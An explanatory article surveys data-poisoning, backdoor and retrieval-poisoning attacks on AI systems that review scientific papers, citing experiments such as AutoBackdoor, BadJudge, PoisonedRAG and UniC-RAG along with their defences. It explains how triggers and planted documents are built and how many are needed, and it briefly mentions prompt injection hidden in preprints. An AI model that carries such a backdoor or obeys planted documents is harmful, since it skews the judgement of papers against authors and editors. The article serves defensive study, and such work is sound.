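# Data poisoning and retrieval attacks on AI systems that help evaluate scientific papers

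## How an AI reviewer uses training data and retrieved papers

Before a journal or conference publishes a scientific paper, it usually asks a few experts to review it, and they often score it too. This process, called peer review, doesn't have enough reviewers. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the largest in computer science, received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as a year earlier. Organisers, authors and reviewers have all turned to large language models for help. An AI reviewer is a language-model system that writes a review of a paper, scores it or judges its novelty.

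An AI reviewer's background knowledge comes from its training data (the web pages, books and papers from which the model learned) and from literature that the system looks up for each manuscript. This lookup is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search step fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before the model writes its answer.

An outsider can try to corrupt either the training data or the retrieved papers. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Retrieval poisoning leaves the model unchanged and puts documents, called planted documents, where the search step will find them. So far, these attacks are mostly a potential risk. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, knew of no confirmed attack aimed at datasets of academic papers, though related methods have worked in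 other domains. Few experiments test reviewing systems directly. Many of the available numbers come from question answering, medicine and research agents, and whether they apply to scoring papers must be argued case by case.

### AI reviewers in use

The largest deployment of AI reviewing took place at AAAI-26. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, at under a dollar per paper. They contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer, but senior committee members could read them when deciding which papers advanced to the second phase. In a voluntary survey, 13.8% of the committee members who answered said that the AI review had changed their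 evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed. A slanted review that persuaded readers at the same rate would have influenced about one in seven.

Reliance on such reviews is likely to grow because their quality has risen fast. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of 124 manuscripts with 134 human reviews of the same manuscripts, which came from a Harvard service that pays outside experts well for long, constructive comments. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, judged each pair blind and picked the AI review every time. Models may favour machine prose, so human judgements matter more here. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that three former journal editors picked the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims at about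 a third of the human rate and cited no fabricated sources.

The comparison measures how well a review helps an author improve a paper. AI reviewers seem to do worse at deciding what to publish. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four accepted nearly everything. The other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds, while the conference had accepted less than a quarter. These models are older than the one King and Worthington used, so the gap may have narrowed since.

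Some reviewers also use language models unofficially. ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with over 17,000 reviewers, banned some of them from using language models at all. Dudík reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) that 22.5% of the respondents under the ban said in an anonymous survey afterwards that they had used one anyway. An organiser can choose and inspect what an official system searches, but nobody can do that for a chatbot a reviewer uses privately.

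### From manuscript to score

Jiang and Ng describe a free public AI reviewer in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*. The system first converts a manuscript's PDF into plain structured text and checks that it is an academic paper. A language model then reads the text and writes broad and narrow search queries to find benchmarks, competing methods, papers on the same problem, and papers with related techniques.

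A commercial search service runs the queries and returns papers on arXiv, the open server where researchers post manuscripts before (or without) peer review. The system first downloads only the titles, authors and abstracts. The model uses these to pick the most relevant papers, and for each one it decides whether to use the abstract or to read and summarise the full text. The model then receives the manuscript and the summaries together and writes the review.

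A score, where the service gives one, comes out in two steps. The model rates the paper on seven dimensions, among them originality and how well the paper places itself relative to prior work. A linear regression then turns the seven ratings into one number:

final score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₇x₇

Here each x is a rating and each b is a fixed weight. Jiang and Ng fitted the weights on 150 submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference with public reviews, and tested them on 147 others. The rank correlation between the AI score and one human reviewer's score was 0.42, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers. A planted paper could lower the AI score by making the manuscript look derivative. If the originality rating drops by one point and the other six ratings stay the same, the final score drops by the weight on originality.

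The AAAI-26 system gives retrieval a narrower role. It works through five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness, significance), and only the last, significance, can search the web. Each stage receives the results of the earlier ones, so text from the web should reach the draft review without affecting the checks of the mathematics.

The significance stage covers the system's weakest subject. Biswas and colleagues planted errors in copies of published papers and counted how many the reviews caught. The final reviews caught 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. The significance stage on its own had caught 53%, so the final reviews left out some of its findings. A planted document's influence might also weaken between that stage and the final review, but the experiment did not test this. Survey respondents complained most often about poor judgement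 of novelty and importance, which a literature search is supposed to improve.

### How documents are ranked

The collection that a search step can draw on is its corpus, and the component that ranks the corpus is the retriever. Most retrievers rank by embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a small model computes from a text, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get lists pointing in similar directions. The retriever computes one for the query, q, and compares it with the stored one for each document, d, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

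sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The retriever sorts the documents by this value and passes on the top k. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show what happens when someone adds a document. Let the query be (3, 4) and k be 2.

| Document | Embedding | Similarity to query | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
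| A | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 1 | 2 |
| B | (0, 5) | 0.80 | 2 | 3 |
| C | (5, 0) | 0.60 | 3 | 4 |
| New document | (5, 12) | 0.97 | – | 1 |

Before the new document is added, the model reads A and B. Afterwards, it reads the new document and A. B has not changed and may be the one paper that would have settled the question, but the model no longer reads it. The new document did not have to rank first to displace B. Any similarity above 0.80 would have been enough, whether or not the document was true, because no term in the formula measures truth. The size of the corpus does not protect B, because even among ten million documents, a new one only has to exceed the similarity of the document in place k.

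Working systems add more steps to this rule. The novelty checker in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) first gathers candidates from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, by keyword and by matching passages. It keeps the 100 with the highest cosine similarity to the idea under test. A language model then reranks those by comparing purpose, mechanism, evaluation and field of application, and the top ten go to the model that judges novelty. A planted document would have to pass all of these steps, but they check only its relevance, not its soundness.

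The reviewer in *AppliedScientist* (2026) merges the rankings from an embedding search and a keyword search, so a document that does well in only one of them is less likely to rank high overall. The United Nations University's review system, described in its *From Months to Days*, has an optional literature mode that sorts papers by citation count. A newly planted paper with no citations would start at the bottom of that list, but so would a legitimate new paper.

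### Where an outsider's text can get in

Poisoning the training data is the slowest way to attack an AI reviewer and has the widest effect. Model developers collect text from the open web and from scientific repositories, so in principle anyone who publishes there can contribute, but they have to do it early. The GPT-5 model behind the AAAI-26 reviews had a knowledge cutoff of September 30, 2024, and the conference ran its reviewing from August to November 2025. To influence those reviews through the model's general training, an attacker would have had to publish the text most of a year ahead, without knowing which model the organisers would pick. A successful attack lasts as long as the model stays in service and can affect every paper the model reviews. An attacker can also aim for a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, so that only papers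 with the trigger are affected.

Retrieved documents can affect reviews on a shorter timescale than training data. Anyone who can add a document to the corpus can attempt an attack, and the document can influence reviews from the day the search service indexes it until somebody removes it. It affects manuscripts whose search queries are close enough to its content to retrieve it. These can equally be the attacker's own manuscripts or a rival's, and the rival can't see what the search returned unless the review cites it. Wang and colleagues imitated this attack by giving AI reviewers slanted summaries of related work directly, a method known as contextual poisoning.

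Only a manuscript's authors can control its text, and what they write there affects one review of one paper. The best-known abuse of the manuscript is prompt injection, which is text inside a document that the model obeys as an instruction. Some authors have already hidden such text in their preprints. A planted document can influence a review without containing any instructions if the model reads it as evidence.

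The same text can reach AI reviewers by all three routes. An author might submit a manuscript and post it on a preprint server, where AI reviewers can retrieve it while evaluating other people's papers. A year later, a developer might collect it as training data.

### What the systems search

How easily a stranger can add a document depends on the corpus. A curated archive, such as the proceedings of a refereed conference, contains only papers that editors have accepted, so an attacker has to get a paper through peer review or pay to bypass it. A preprint server such as arXiv screens submissions for form and subject but does not referee them, so anyone who writes a plausible paper and meets its posting conditions can be in the corpus within days. On the open web, an attacker only has to get a search engine to index the page. Semantic Scholar combines the first two kinds of corpus, listing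 both journal articles and preprints.

The AAAI-26 system searched the web, which seems the option most exposed to planted documents. Its instructions told the model to use only published work from relevant venues and to disregard preprints. This is sensible, but the instruction doesn't filter the search results, so it protects the system only as well as the model can tell a refereed paper from an imitation. Biswas and colleagues checked 100 of the reviews for invented references and found that practically all of the 1,356 citations pointed to real works. That check would not detect planted documents, because they are also real works that someone has posted.

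Some systems also restrict retrieved papers by date. *AppliedScientist* drops any paper that appeared less than three months before the manuscript's submission date. The rule is meant to keep the reviewer from faulting authors for not citing work that did not exist yet, but it would also exclude a document that someone writes in response to a particular submission. The trained reviewer in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) also searches arXiv with an end date, but the model has to fill in the date itself for each search.

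Not all AI review systems search the literature. Jiang and Ng's public reviewer does, AAAI-26's system did in one of its five stages, and UNU's does only if the user turns search on. King and Worthington tested their model with the manuscript and reviewer guidelines but no tools, and again with web access, when it averaged 12.4 searches per review. Without tools, the model retrieves no papers that an attacker could poison, but an attacker could still target its training data.

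Several conferences have made less use of automated judgement. For CHI 2027, a conference on human–computer interaction, Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*, describe tools for checking that submissions are complete, matching papers to reviewers and supporting desk rejection, with humans making every consequential decision. A system can do these jobs without looking up prior work. The 2026 experiment at NeurIPS gives consenting reviewers a chat interface to a language model, and its public description mentions no literature search. Google's Paper Assistant Tool gave authors feedback before the ICML 2026 deadline, and Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, stress that this feedback never reached reviewers or chairs. Retrieval poisoning may therefore currently affect only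 some deployed AI reviewers.

### Two ways to measure the damage

Security researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the attacker gets the intended output. This measure suits questions with one right answer, because there is little doubt about whether the attack worked. If planted documents make a system name the wrong capital city in 80 questions out of 100, the rate is 80%.

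A review score has no single right answer, so somebody has to decide what counts as success. Put the line for acceptance at 6 on a ten-point scale. A paper that slips from 6.1 to 5.9 is then a success for the attacker, while one that falls from 9 to 7 is a failure, though it lost ten times as much. Score shift avoids the arbitrary line. It is the mean change in a paper's score between the manipulated and the unmanipulated condition:

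score shift = (1/n) Σ (manipulated score − unmanipulated score)

Wang and colleagues used this measure on 100 ICLR 2025 submissions. When they added a sentence saying that a paper came from a lesser-known institution, the scores from two AI reviewers fell by an average of 0.72 points on a scale from 0 to 10. However, an average can hide large losses for a few papers. A shift of −0.3 can mean that every paper lost 0.3 points, or that ten papers in a hundred lost three points each and the rest lost nothing.

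AI reviewers' scores also vary when nobody is attacking. A University of Auckland study ran AI reviewers ten times on the same ICLR papers, and the most consistent model gave identical scores in all ten runs for only 56.5% of them, according to *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026). Despite the title, 56.5% is the share that did not drift. Comparing one review before a manipulation with one after it therefore shows very little about a single paper. To detect a shift of a few tenths of a point, an experimenter needs many papers or many repeated reviews of each, preferably both.

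## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Some AI reviewers are general models that follow instructions, and others are models trained further on real reviews. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) describes training on reviews as the older approach and scores manuscripts using instructions alone. The AAAI-26 system also relied on instructions. A poisoned collection of reviews mainly threatens systems trained on it. To affect a system that uses only instructions, poisoned data has to enter the underlying model's general training, and its effect has to survive any changes the developer makes to the model afterwards.

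### How altered reviews create a backdoor

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, specialised dataset. For an AI reviewer, each example pairs a paper x with a review y that somebody wrote about it. Training raises p(y | x), the probability that the model produces this review when it reads this paper. An attacker adds examples in which the paper x̃ contains a chosen trigger and the review y* is the one the attacker wants. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBackdoor*, write the quantity that training then minimises as a sum over clean pairs plus a weighted sum over poisoned pairs:

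total loss = Σ −log p(y | x) + λ Σ −log p(y* | x̃)

The weight λ sets how much the poisoned pairs count. Someone who only contributes records to a public dataset can't choose λ, but contributing more poisoned records has much the same effect as raising it.

Suppose a weak paper contains the trigger, and the model gives the verdict "strong accept" a probability of 0.02. That verdict adds −log 0.02, or about 3.9, to the poisoned sum. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the contribution drops to about 0.1. Praising every paper would also lower the poisoned sum, but it would raise the clean sum, because the clean pairs include many weak papers with critical reviews. Both sums can be small only if the verdict depends on the trigger. A developer who tests the finished model on papers without the trigger therefore sees normal reviews.

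### The test on conference reviews

*AutoBackdoor* uses a language-model agent to run an entire backdoor attack. The agent proposes a trigger that suits the topic, writes poisoned examples, revises the unconvincing ones and starts the fine-tuning. In November 2025 Li and colleagues reported trying it on several tasks, including peer review, where they knew of no earlier test of a backdoor.

The researchers collected 5,000 paper-review pairs from the ICLR conferences of 2023 to 2025. They dropped submissions without a meta-review (the summary written at the end of the process) and reviews of fewer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which left 2,247 pairs. They used a version of Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, that accepts very long inputs. The triggers were bland statements about the study's importance, either one sentence or a full paragraph, and the poisoned reviews gave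 a "strong accept" whatever the paper's quality.

The attack's success depended heavily on the order of training. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on clean and poisoned pairs together, the success rate stayed below 23%, even with half of the pairs poisoned. They call this training from scratch, although the model was already a working chatbot. They also tried teaching the model to review from clean pairs first, then fine-tuning it again on data that included poisoned pairs. With the one-sentence trigger, the success rate of this two-stage attack on 100 test papers was 8% when a tenth of the second-stage data was poisoned, 21% at three tenths, 32% at four tenths and 56% at half. The paragraph-long trigger reached at most 51%.

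Li and colleagues conclude that a model must be able to review papers before an attacker can corrupt its reviewing. They measured ordinary review quality by agreement with GPT-4o on papers without the trigger, and the results fit this conclusion. For the two-stage models, 65 to 85% of reviews agreed with GPT-4o's, compared with 21 to 52% for the models trained from scratch. But the two-stage models also had more training and saw the poisoned data last, so the experiment doesn't isolate reviewing ability as the cause.

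A success rate of 56% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model would have given a "strong accept" anyway. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) found that several unpoisoned open-weight models gave papers mean scores between 7.56 and 8.98 out of 10. The baseline rate in Li and colleagues' experiment was probably low, because further training on clean reviews reduced the rate to 0% on papers that still contained the trigger. It is less clear whether poisoning inflated the model's scores for every paper. Agreement with GPT-4o is a weak check on this, since GPT-4o's scores may be inflated too. Comparing the poisoned model's scores with and without the trigger would have shown how much of the increase the trigger caused.

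The success rate in the paper's abstract is much higher, at over 90%, but it comes from other tasks. In one, the model learned to recommend McDonald's whenever a question mentioned fast food. In another, it learned to describe McDonald's as a famous AI company. With 200 poisoned examples added to 1,000 clean ones, the recommendation attack succeeded in 94 to 96% of cases on three open models. The false-description attack succeeded in 98% and 100% of cases on two of them, but only 63% on a smaller Qwen model. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's public service, the recommendation attack succeeded in 99.85% of cases. All of these tests used short questions, and even an unpoisoned Llama model named McDonald's in 33% of the fast-food prompts.

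### Why papers may weaken a trigger

Li and colleagues suspect that the length of a paper dilutes the trigger. The trigger is a single sentence in the abstract, and thousands of words of methods and results separate it from the verdict. Much of that text gives the model legitimate reasons to rate the paper lower. The trigger is also ordinary language. Many clean papers contain similar self-praise and get mediocre reviews, so the model partly learns from the clean pairs to ignore such sentences. A nonsense word would avoid this problem, but a human reader would notice it.

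Some related evidence supports the idea. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark, used ten poisoned examples to bias chatbots towards particular names, places or years. Success fell steadily as the target got longer, and roughly doubled when each poisoned example mentioned the target five times instead of once. However, if dilution were the whole explanation, a paragraph should have worked better than a sentence as a trigger for reviews, but it did slightly worse.

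The training settings may explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) of 0.0001 for the McDonald's tasks and a tenth of that for reviews. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a lower learning rate made poisoning harder when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to switch from English to German at a trigger. Lowering the learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

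The review model was probably also adjusted far fewer times during training. A McDonald's model trained on 1,200 examples, with three passes and two examples per adjustment, was adjusted 1,800 times. The review experiment was capped at one million training tokens and used 16 examples per adjustment. If a paper and its review take 10,000 tokens, about 100 pairs fit under the cap, and three passes over them make about 19 adjustments. An attacker with a bigger budget might therefore do better than 56%, so that low figure doesn't prove that long papers protect a reviewer.

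### Backdoors in models that give scores

The closest evidence on scoring comes from models that grade other models' answers. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on partly poisoned data to grade chatbot answers from 1 to 5. The effect of the poisoning depended on how much of the data the attacker controlled.

When the attacker fully controlled the texts, their grades and the choice of examples to poison, the score for the attacker's answers rose from 1.5 to 4.9 on a five-point scale. In this condition, Tong and colleagues put the trigger only into answers that had not earned the top grade, then changed the grade to 5. Nothing except the trigger could explain these grades, so the model learned to strongly associate it with a 5. Poisoning 1% of the data was enough to triple the attacker's score.

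An attacker who could publish text but not choose its grade had to put the trigger into answers that were already excellent. This still inflated scores by 20%. This attacker's position is the closest to that of an author in a public review dataset, who writes the paper while other people write the reviews and choose the scores. A dishonest reviewer can give undeserved praise but needs an author's help to put the trigger in the paper.

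These results apply to AI reviewers more directly than the McDonald's tasks do, because the output is a grade. They show that a backdoor can control a numerical judgement. But the graded texts were short chatbot answers, and the attacker's chatbot put the trigger into every one, so these results don't establish how much a backdoor would shift the grade of a ten-page paper.

### Poison in general training data

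The study by Souly and colleagues, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, is best known for its experiments on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues instead used fixed numbers of poisoned documents, training 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 of them. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more clean text.

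Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens. The models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it. A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. An increase of 50 meant visibly damaged text, and the triggered outputs exceeded 200.

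Later work suggests that size alone does not protect a model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested poisoning that makes coding agents produce fixed strings, and found that success rose steadily as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The paper leaves open whether poisoning can also plant behaviour that adapts to the situation. A biased review would combine the two, since "strong accept" is a fixed string but the arguments for it have to fit the paper under review.

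In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues studied poisoning that instills false beliefs without a trigger. They simulated an attack on The Pile, a widely used training dataset, and found that replacing 0.001% of its tokens with medical misinformation made models trained on it more likely to produce harmful statements. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they reported that 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation cost five dollars and that harmful content increased by 4.8%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so routine testing would have missed the damage.

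Both studies show that a small amount of text can have a lasting effect on a model, but neither produced a biased reviewer. Souly and colleagues implanted gibberish, which any editor would notice and discard. Alber and colleagues implanted false medical statements but didn't ask their models to judge a paper. A model that has absorbed a false claim about vaccines might mark down a study that contradicts it, but that is a guess. Neither study establishes how much text it would take to change a verdict, which depends on many features of a paper at once.

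An attacker would also have to get the text into the training data. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* counts arXiv among the sources that are hard to corrupt, because it screens submissions. That is reasonable for crude medical misinformation, but a competent paper with one trigger sentence would pass that screening.

### Weak papers without a trigger

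An attacker might also try to lower a reviewer's standards in general. Wang and colleagues describe doing this by flooding the training data with low-quality papers, which they call data contamination. Each paper looks harmless, but together they could change what the model treats as normal work. The attack needs more material than a backdoor and is harder to aim, because it would help everyone's weak papers, not just the attacker's.

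The effect of adding weak papers to the training data should depend on the kind of training. In general pretraining, papers come without verdicts, so a large number of weak ones could make weak work look typical to the model. In fine-tuning on paper-review pairs, a weak paper with an honest, critical review is a good example and might even improve the model's reviewing, so the attacker would also need reviews that give weak papers undeserved praise.

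Nobody seems to have measured this effect on a trained AI reviewer. Wang and colleagues present their contextual poisoning test as evidence of it, but that test did not alter the reviewer's training. The closest measurements are of simpler biases. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) added public comments favouring one of two entities to pretraining data, then measured how often a model preferred that entity. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, a very small model of 65 million parameters preferred it 73.9% of the time, up from 55.3%. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the increase shrank from 18.6 points to 7.4. Models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of the effect. Ordinary later training would remove most of a lowered standard if it behaved like a slanted preference, but it may not.

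*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also studies poison without a trigger, by mixing gibberish and unrequested French translations into the data. It finds that the damage depends on both model size and how far training has progressed. The paper measures damage by the model's perplexity on clean text, which reflects general language ability but is weak evidence of a model's standards for good research.

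Review datasets may already be poisoned by accident. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis that attributed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews at several AI conferences to language models. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that fully machine-written reviews gave papers substantially higher scores than human reviews did at every level of quality, and that their scores barely rose as papers got better. A developer who trains on recent conference reviews without removing the machine-written ones may end up with an AI reviewer that scores generously and does little to separate good papers from bad.

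### How many records an attacker would need

The answer depends on whether success follows the number of poisoned records or their share of the dataset. Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered most in fine-tuning too. With GPT-3.5, the attack that switched the language passed 80% success at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They fitted these results with

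success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. With its rounded constant, the formula gives counts below those they observed, but it shows how little n matters. Making the dataset a hundred times larger, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, raises the β needed for 80% success by only about a sixth.

If the share matters instead, an attacker who wants poisoned records to make up a fraction p of the final dataset, and who starts from N clean ones, has to add

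a = pN / (1 − p)

The table applies both rules to review datasets of two sizes. Li and colleagues used the smaller one. The larger has 125,000 pairs, about the scale of the analyses that *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites.

| Rule and its source | Added to 2,247 pairs | Added to 125,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number (Souly and colleagues, language switch) | 50–90 | 50–90 |
| 1% share (Tong and colleagues, graded chatbot answers) | 23 | 1,263 |
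| 10% share (Li and colleagues, 8% success on reviews) | 250 | 13,889 |
| 50% share (Li and colleagues, 56% success on reviews) | 2,247 | 125,000 |

For the large dataset, estimates of the number of poisoned records needed range from 50 to 125,000. The bottom rows probably overstate the number. If the token cap limited Li and colleagues to about 100 pairs, their 50% condition had only about 50 poisoned pairs, and its 56% success rate is not far from what Souly and colleagues saw. If so, somewhere between fifty and a few hundred poisoned records might be enough for a dataset of either size. This estimate extrapolates from a different task, and no experiment has varied the number of clean reviews while holding the number of poisoned ones fixed.

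An attacker would also lose some of the planted pairs. Li and colleagues kept 45% of the pairs they collected. If poisoned pairs survived at the same rate, an attacker would need to plant about 110 to 200 to have 50 to 90 in the final dataset. With four reviews per submission, that would take 28 to 50 papers.

Writing 50 papers is feasible, particularly with AI. Getting glowing reviews for each of them is much harder, because the attacker does not control the reviewers. An attacker could try to recruit reviewers, or submit only strong papers and settle for the weaker effect that Tong and colleagues measured. An easier approach would be to publish a tampered copy of the dataset, in which the attacker can edit both papers and reviews, and hope that developers download it. Anthropic similarly argues that, in pretraining, access to the training data limits attackers more than the number of documents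 does.

### Removing a backdoor

Li and colleagues tested several ways of removing their backdoors. They fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean data and tried pruning, which deletes the less important connections in a model. They also tested CleanGen, which looks for suspicious tokens while the model writes, and CROW, which trains the model to keep its internal states consistent. The table shows the attack success rate afterward. The McDonald's results are for a Llama model with 200 poisoned examples, and the review result is for the one-sentence trigger with half of the data poisoned.

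| Task | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Pruning | CleanGen | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending McDonald's | 96% | 73% | 71% | 76% | 90% |
| Calling McDonald's an AI company | 98% | 69% | 79% | 90% | 93% |
| Peer review | 56% | 0% | – | – | – |

Clean fine-tuning worked far better on reviews than on the short questions, and it reached 0% at the lower poisoning ratios as well. Li and colleagues think relearning a complex task pushes the backdoor out. They also used different training data, with 200 general question-and-answer pairs for the McDonald's tasks and three passes over new clean data for the review model. Part of the difference also comes from the starting point, since a Llama model that recommends McDonald's a third of the time without any poison can't be expected to fall to zero.

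The result is encouraging for developers of AI reviewers, but Li and colleagues tested the defence on only one model and one trigger, and did not test it against an adaptive attack, one designed to survive the defence. The defence also requires a set of reviews that the developer knows are clean. If the poison came from a public dataset, another sample from that dataset may contain it too.

Souly and colleagues also found that clean training weakens backdoors. A backdoor that a Llama model had learned at the start of fine-tuning almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples. Training directly against the bad behaviour took far fewer examples. In GPT-3.5, 50 to 100 German questions with English answers greatly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and with at least 100 its success rate was below 30%. This method only works if the defender already knows what the backdoor does. In earlier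 work they cite, backdoors in larger models survived standard safety training, so the good results on small models may not hold for the models that conferences use.

Tong and colleagues cut the attack success rate to nearly 0%, without loss of grading quality, by averaging the weights of two separately trained judges, one that gives scores and one that picks the better of two answers. This technique, called model merging, takes little computation and doesn't require anyone to find the trigger. Nobody appears to have tried it on an AI reviewer, although a developer who trains several versions of a reviewer could do so easily.

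A trigger that reads naturally is hard to find beforehand. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spot poisoned prompts in the recommendation task, it caught nearly all the prompts with an inserted nonsense word, but only 5 to 8% of the ones their own system had written. Detection would be even harder in papers, because honest authors also call their work an important milestone, and a filter strict enough to catch the trigger would flag many of them. Tong and colleagues raise the same objection to filtering in automated grading, where a false alarm is unfair to an innocent person.

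Alber and colleagues found that three of the usual remedies did not significantly reduce harmful output from models poisoned with false information but no trigger. They instructed a poisoned model to follow the best medical evidence, gave it relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned version on 16,407 medical questions and answers. However, their models had no instruction tuning, so they were poorly equipped to follow the instruction or use the abstracts.

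Checking the output worked better. Alber and colleagues had GPT-4 break each generated passage into triplets of the form "drug, may treat, disease". They looked up each triplet in a knowledge graph (a network of entities and relations) containing 416,302 triplets extracted automatically from the biomedical literature. If a triplet had no match, the system flagged the passage as potentially harmful. This caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the flagged passages were harmful. The check depends on the graph being accurate, and forged abstracts can corrupt graphs of this kind.

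An AI reviewer could use such a check on the factual statements in its reviews, such as a claim that a drug is already known to treat a disease. The check would help little against a forced "strong accept", because no graph contains the correct verdict on a new paper. It would also wrongly flag new findings, because the graph would not yet contain them.

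## How planted documents get retrieved and believed

A planted document has no effect until a search returns it, and the model then reads it alongside other documents that may contradict it. Most experiments on these two steps use factual questions with short answers.

### The two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, turned the hurdles into conditions that a planted document P must meet. Let q be the question and a* the wrong answer that the attacker wants:

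retrieval condition: P is among the top k documents for q

generation condition: the model answers a* when P is the only document it reads

The conditions for being retrieved and being believed can conflict. A document that only repeats the question ranks very high but makes no false claim, while one that argues for the claim may not resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore built each document from two parts, one that resembles the question and one that makes the false claim.

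On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with answers in Wikipedia, the question-like part alone took all of the top five search results but produced the wrong answer for only 3% of questions. The claim alone took about half of the top five and produced the wrong answer for 69%. The complete documents did so for 97%.

In the main experiment, Zou and colleagues picked 100 questions from each of three datasets and planted five documents per question in corpora of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. They knew the questions but had no access to the other texts, the retriever or the answering model. With PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, the attack succeeded for 91 to 99% of questions, depending on the dataset. With seven other models, it succeeded for at least 88%. Without an attack, the system had answered 70 to 83% of the questions correctly.

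The system read only five documents per question, so five planted documents could take every place. They filled 89 to 100% of the places, which left the model with almost nothing true to read. Zou and colleagues also measured success when only some of the five documents were planted:

| Planted documents among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
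| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A planted document retrieved alongside four ordinary ones still succeeded about half the time. Often fewer than four of them contradicted it, because many ordinary documents don't contain the answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and found that most had fewer than three relevant documents among the top five retrieved.

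Zou and colleagues also ran 1,000 questions that they had not targeted. The system retrieved planted documents for 0.3% of these, and the documents changed none of the answers, so an operator who tests the system with ordinary questions would see nothing wrong.

### Fewer documents, more questions

Five documents per question is a lot to plant, particularly if each has to pass for a scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues planted only one per question. Their document mentions the correct answer and dismisses it as outdated, which gives the model a reason to discount the genuine documents it reads next. On the same three datasets, with four OpenAI models, this succeeded for 84 to 98% of questions, compared with 52 to 83% for Zou and colleagues' method when it was limited to one document and had no access to the retriever. Zhang and colleagues' attack worked about as well when the system read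 30 documents instead of five.

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UniC-RAG*, made each document serve several questions. Suppose that a group of queries has the embeddings q₁, …, qₘ and the document has the embedding d. Geng and colleagues measured similarity by the dot product, for which the document's average similarity to the group is

(1/m) Σ (qᵢ · d) = q̄ · d

where q̄ is the mean of the query embeddings. A document that is close to the mean therefore ranks well for the whole group, as long as the queries are similar to each other. Geng and colleagues sorted 500 queries into 100 groups of similar queries and planted one document per group. On Natural Questions, a planted document reached the top five for 94.2% of the queries, compared with 72.2% when they formed the groups at random.

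Across four corpora, the largest with 48 million texts, searches returned at least one planted document for 93.2% of queries on average, and the attack succeeded for 81.2%. Geng and colleagues also report success rates above 90% with 100 planted documents against as many as 2,000 queries. Those rates seem to be a best case, since the attack reached 90% success on only one of the four corpora in the main experiment.

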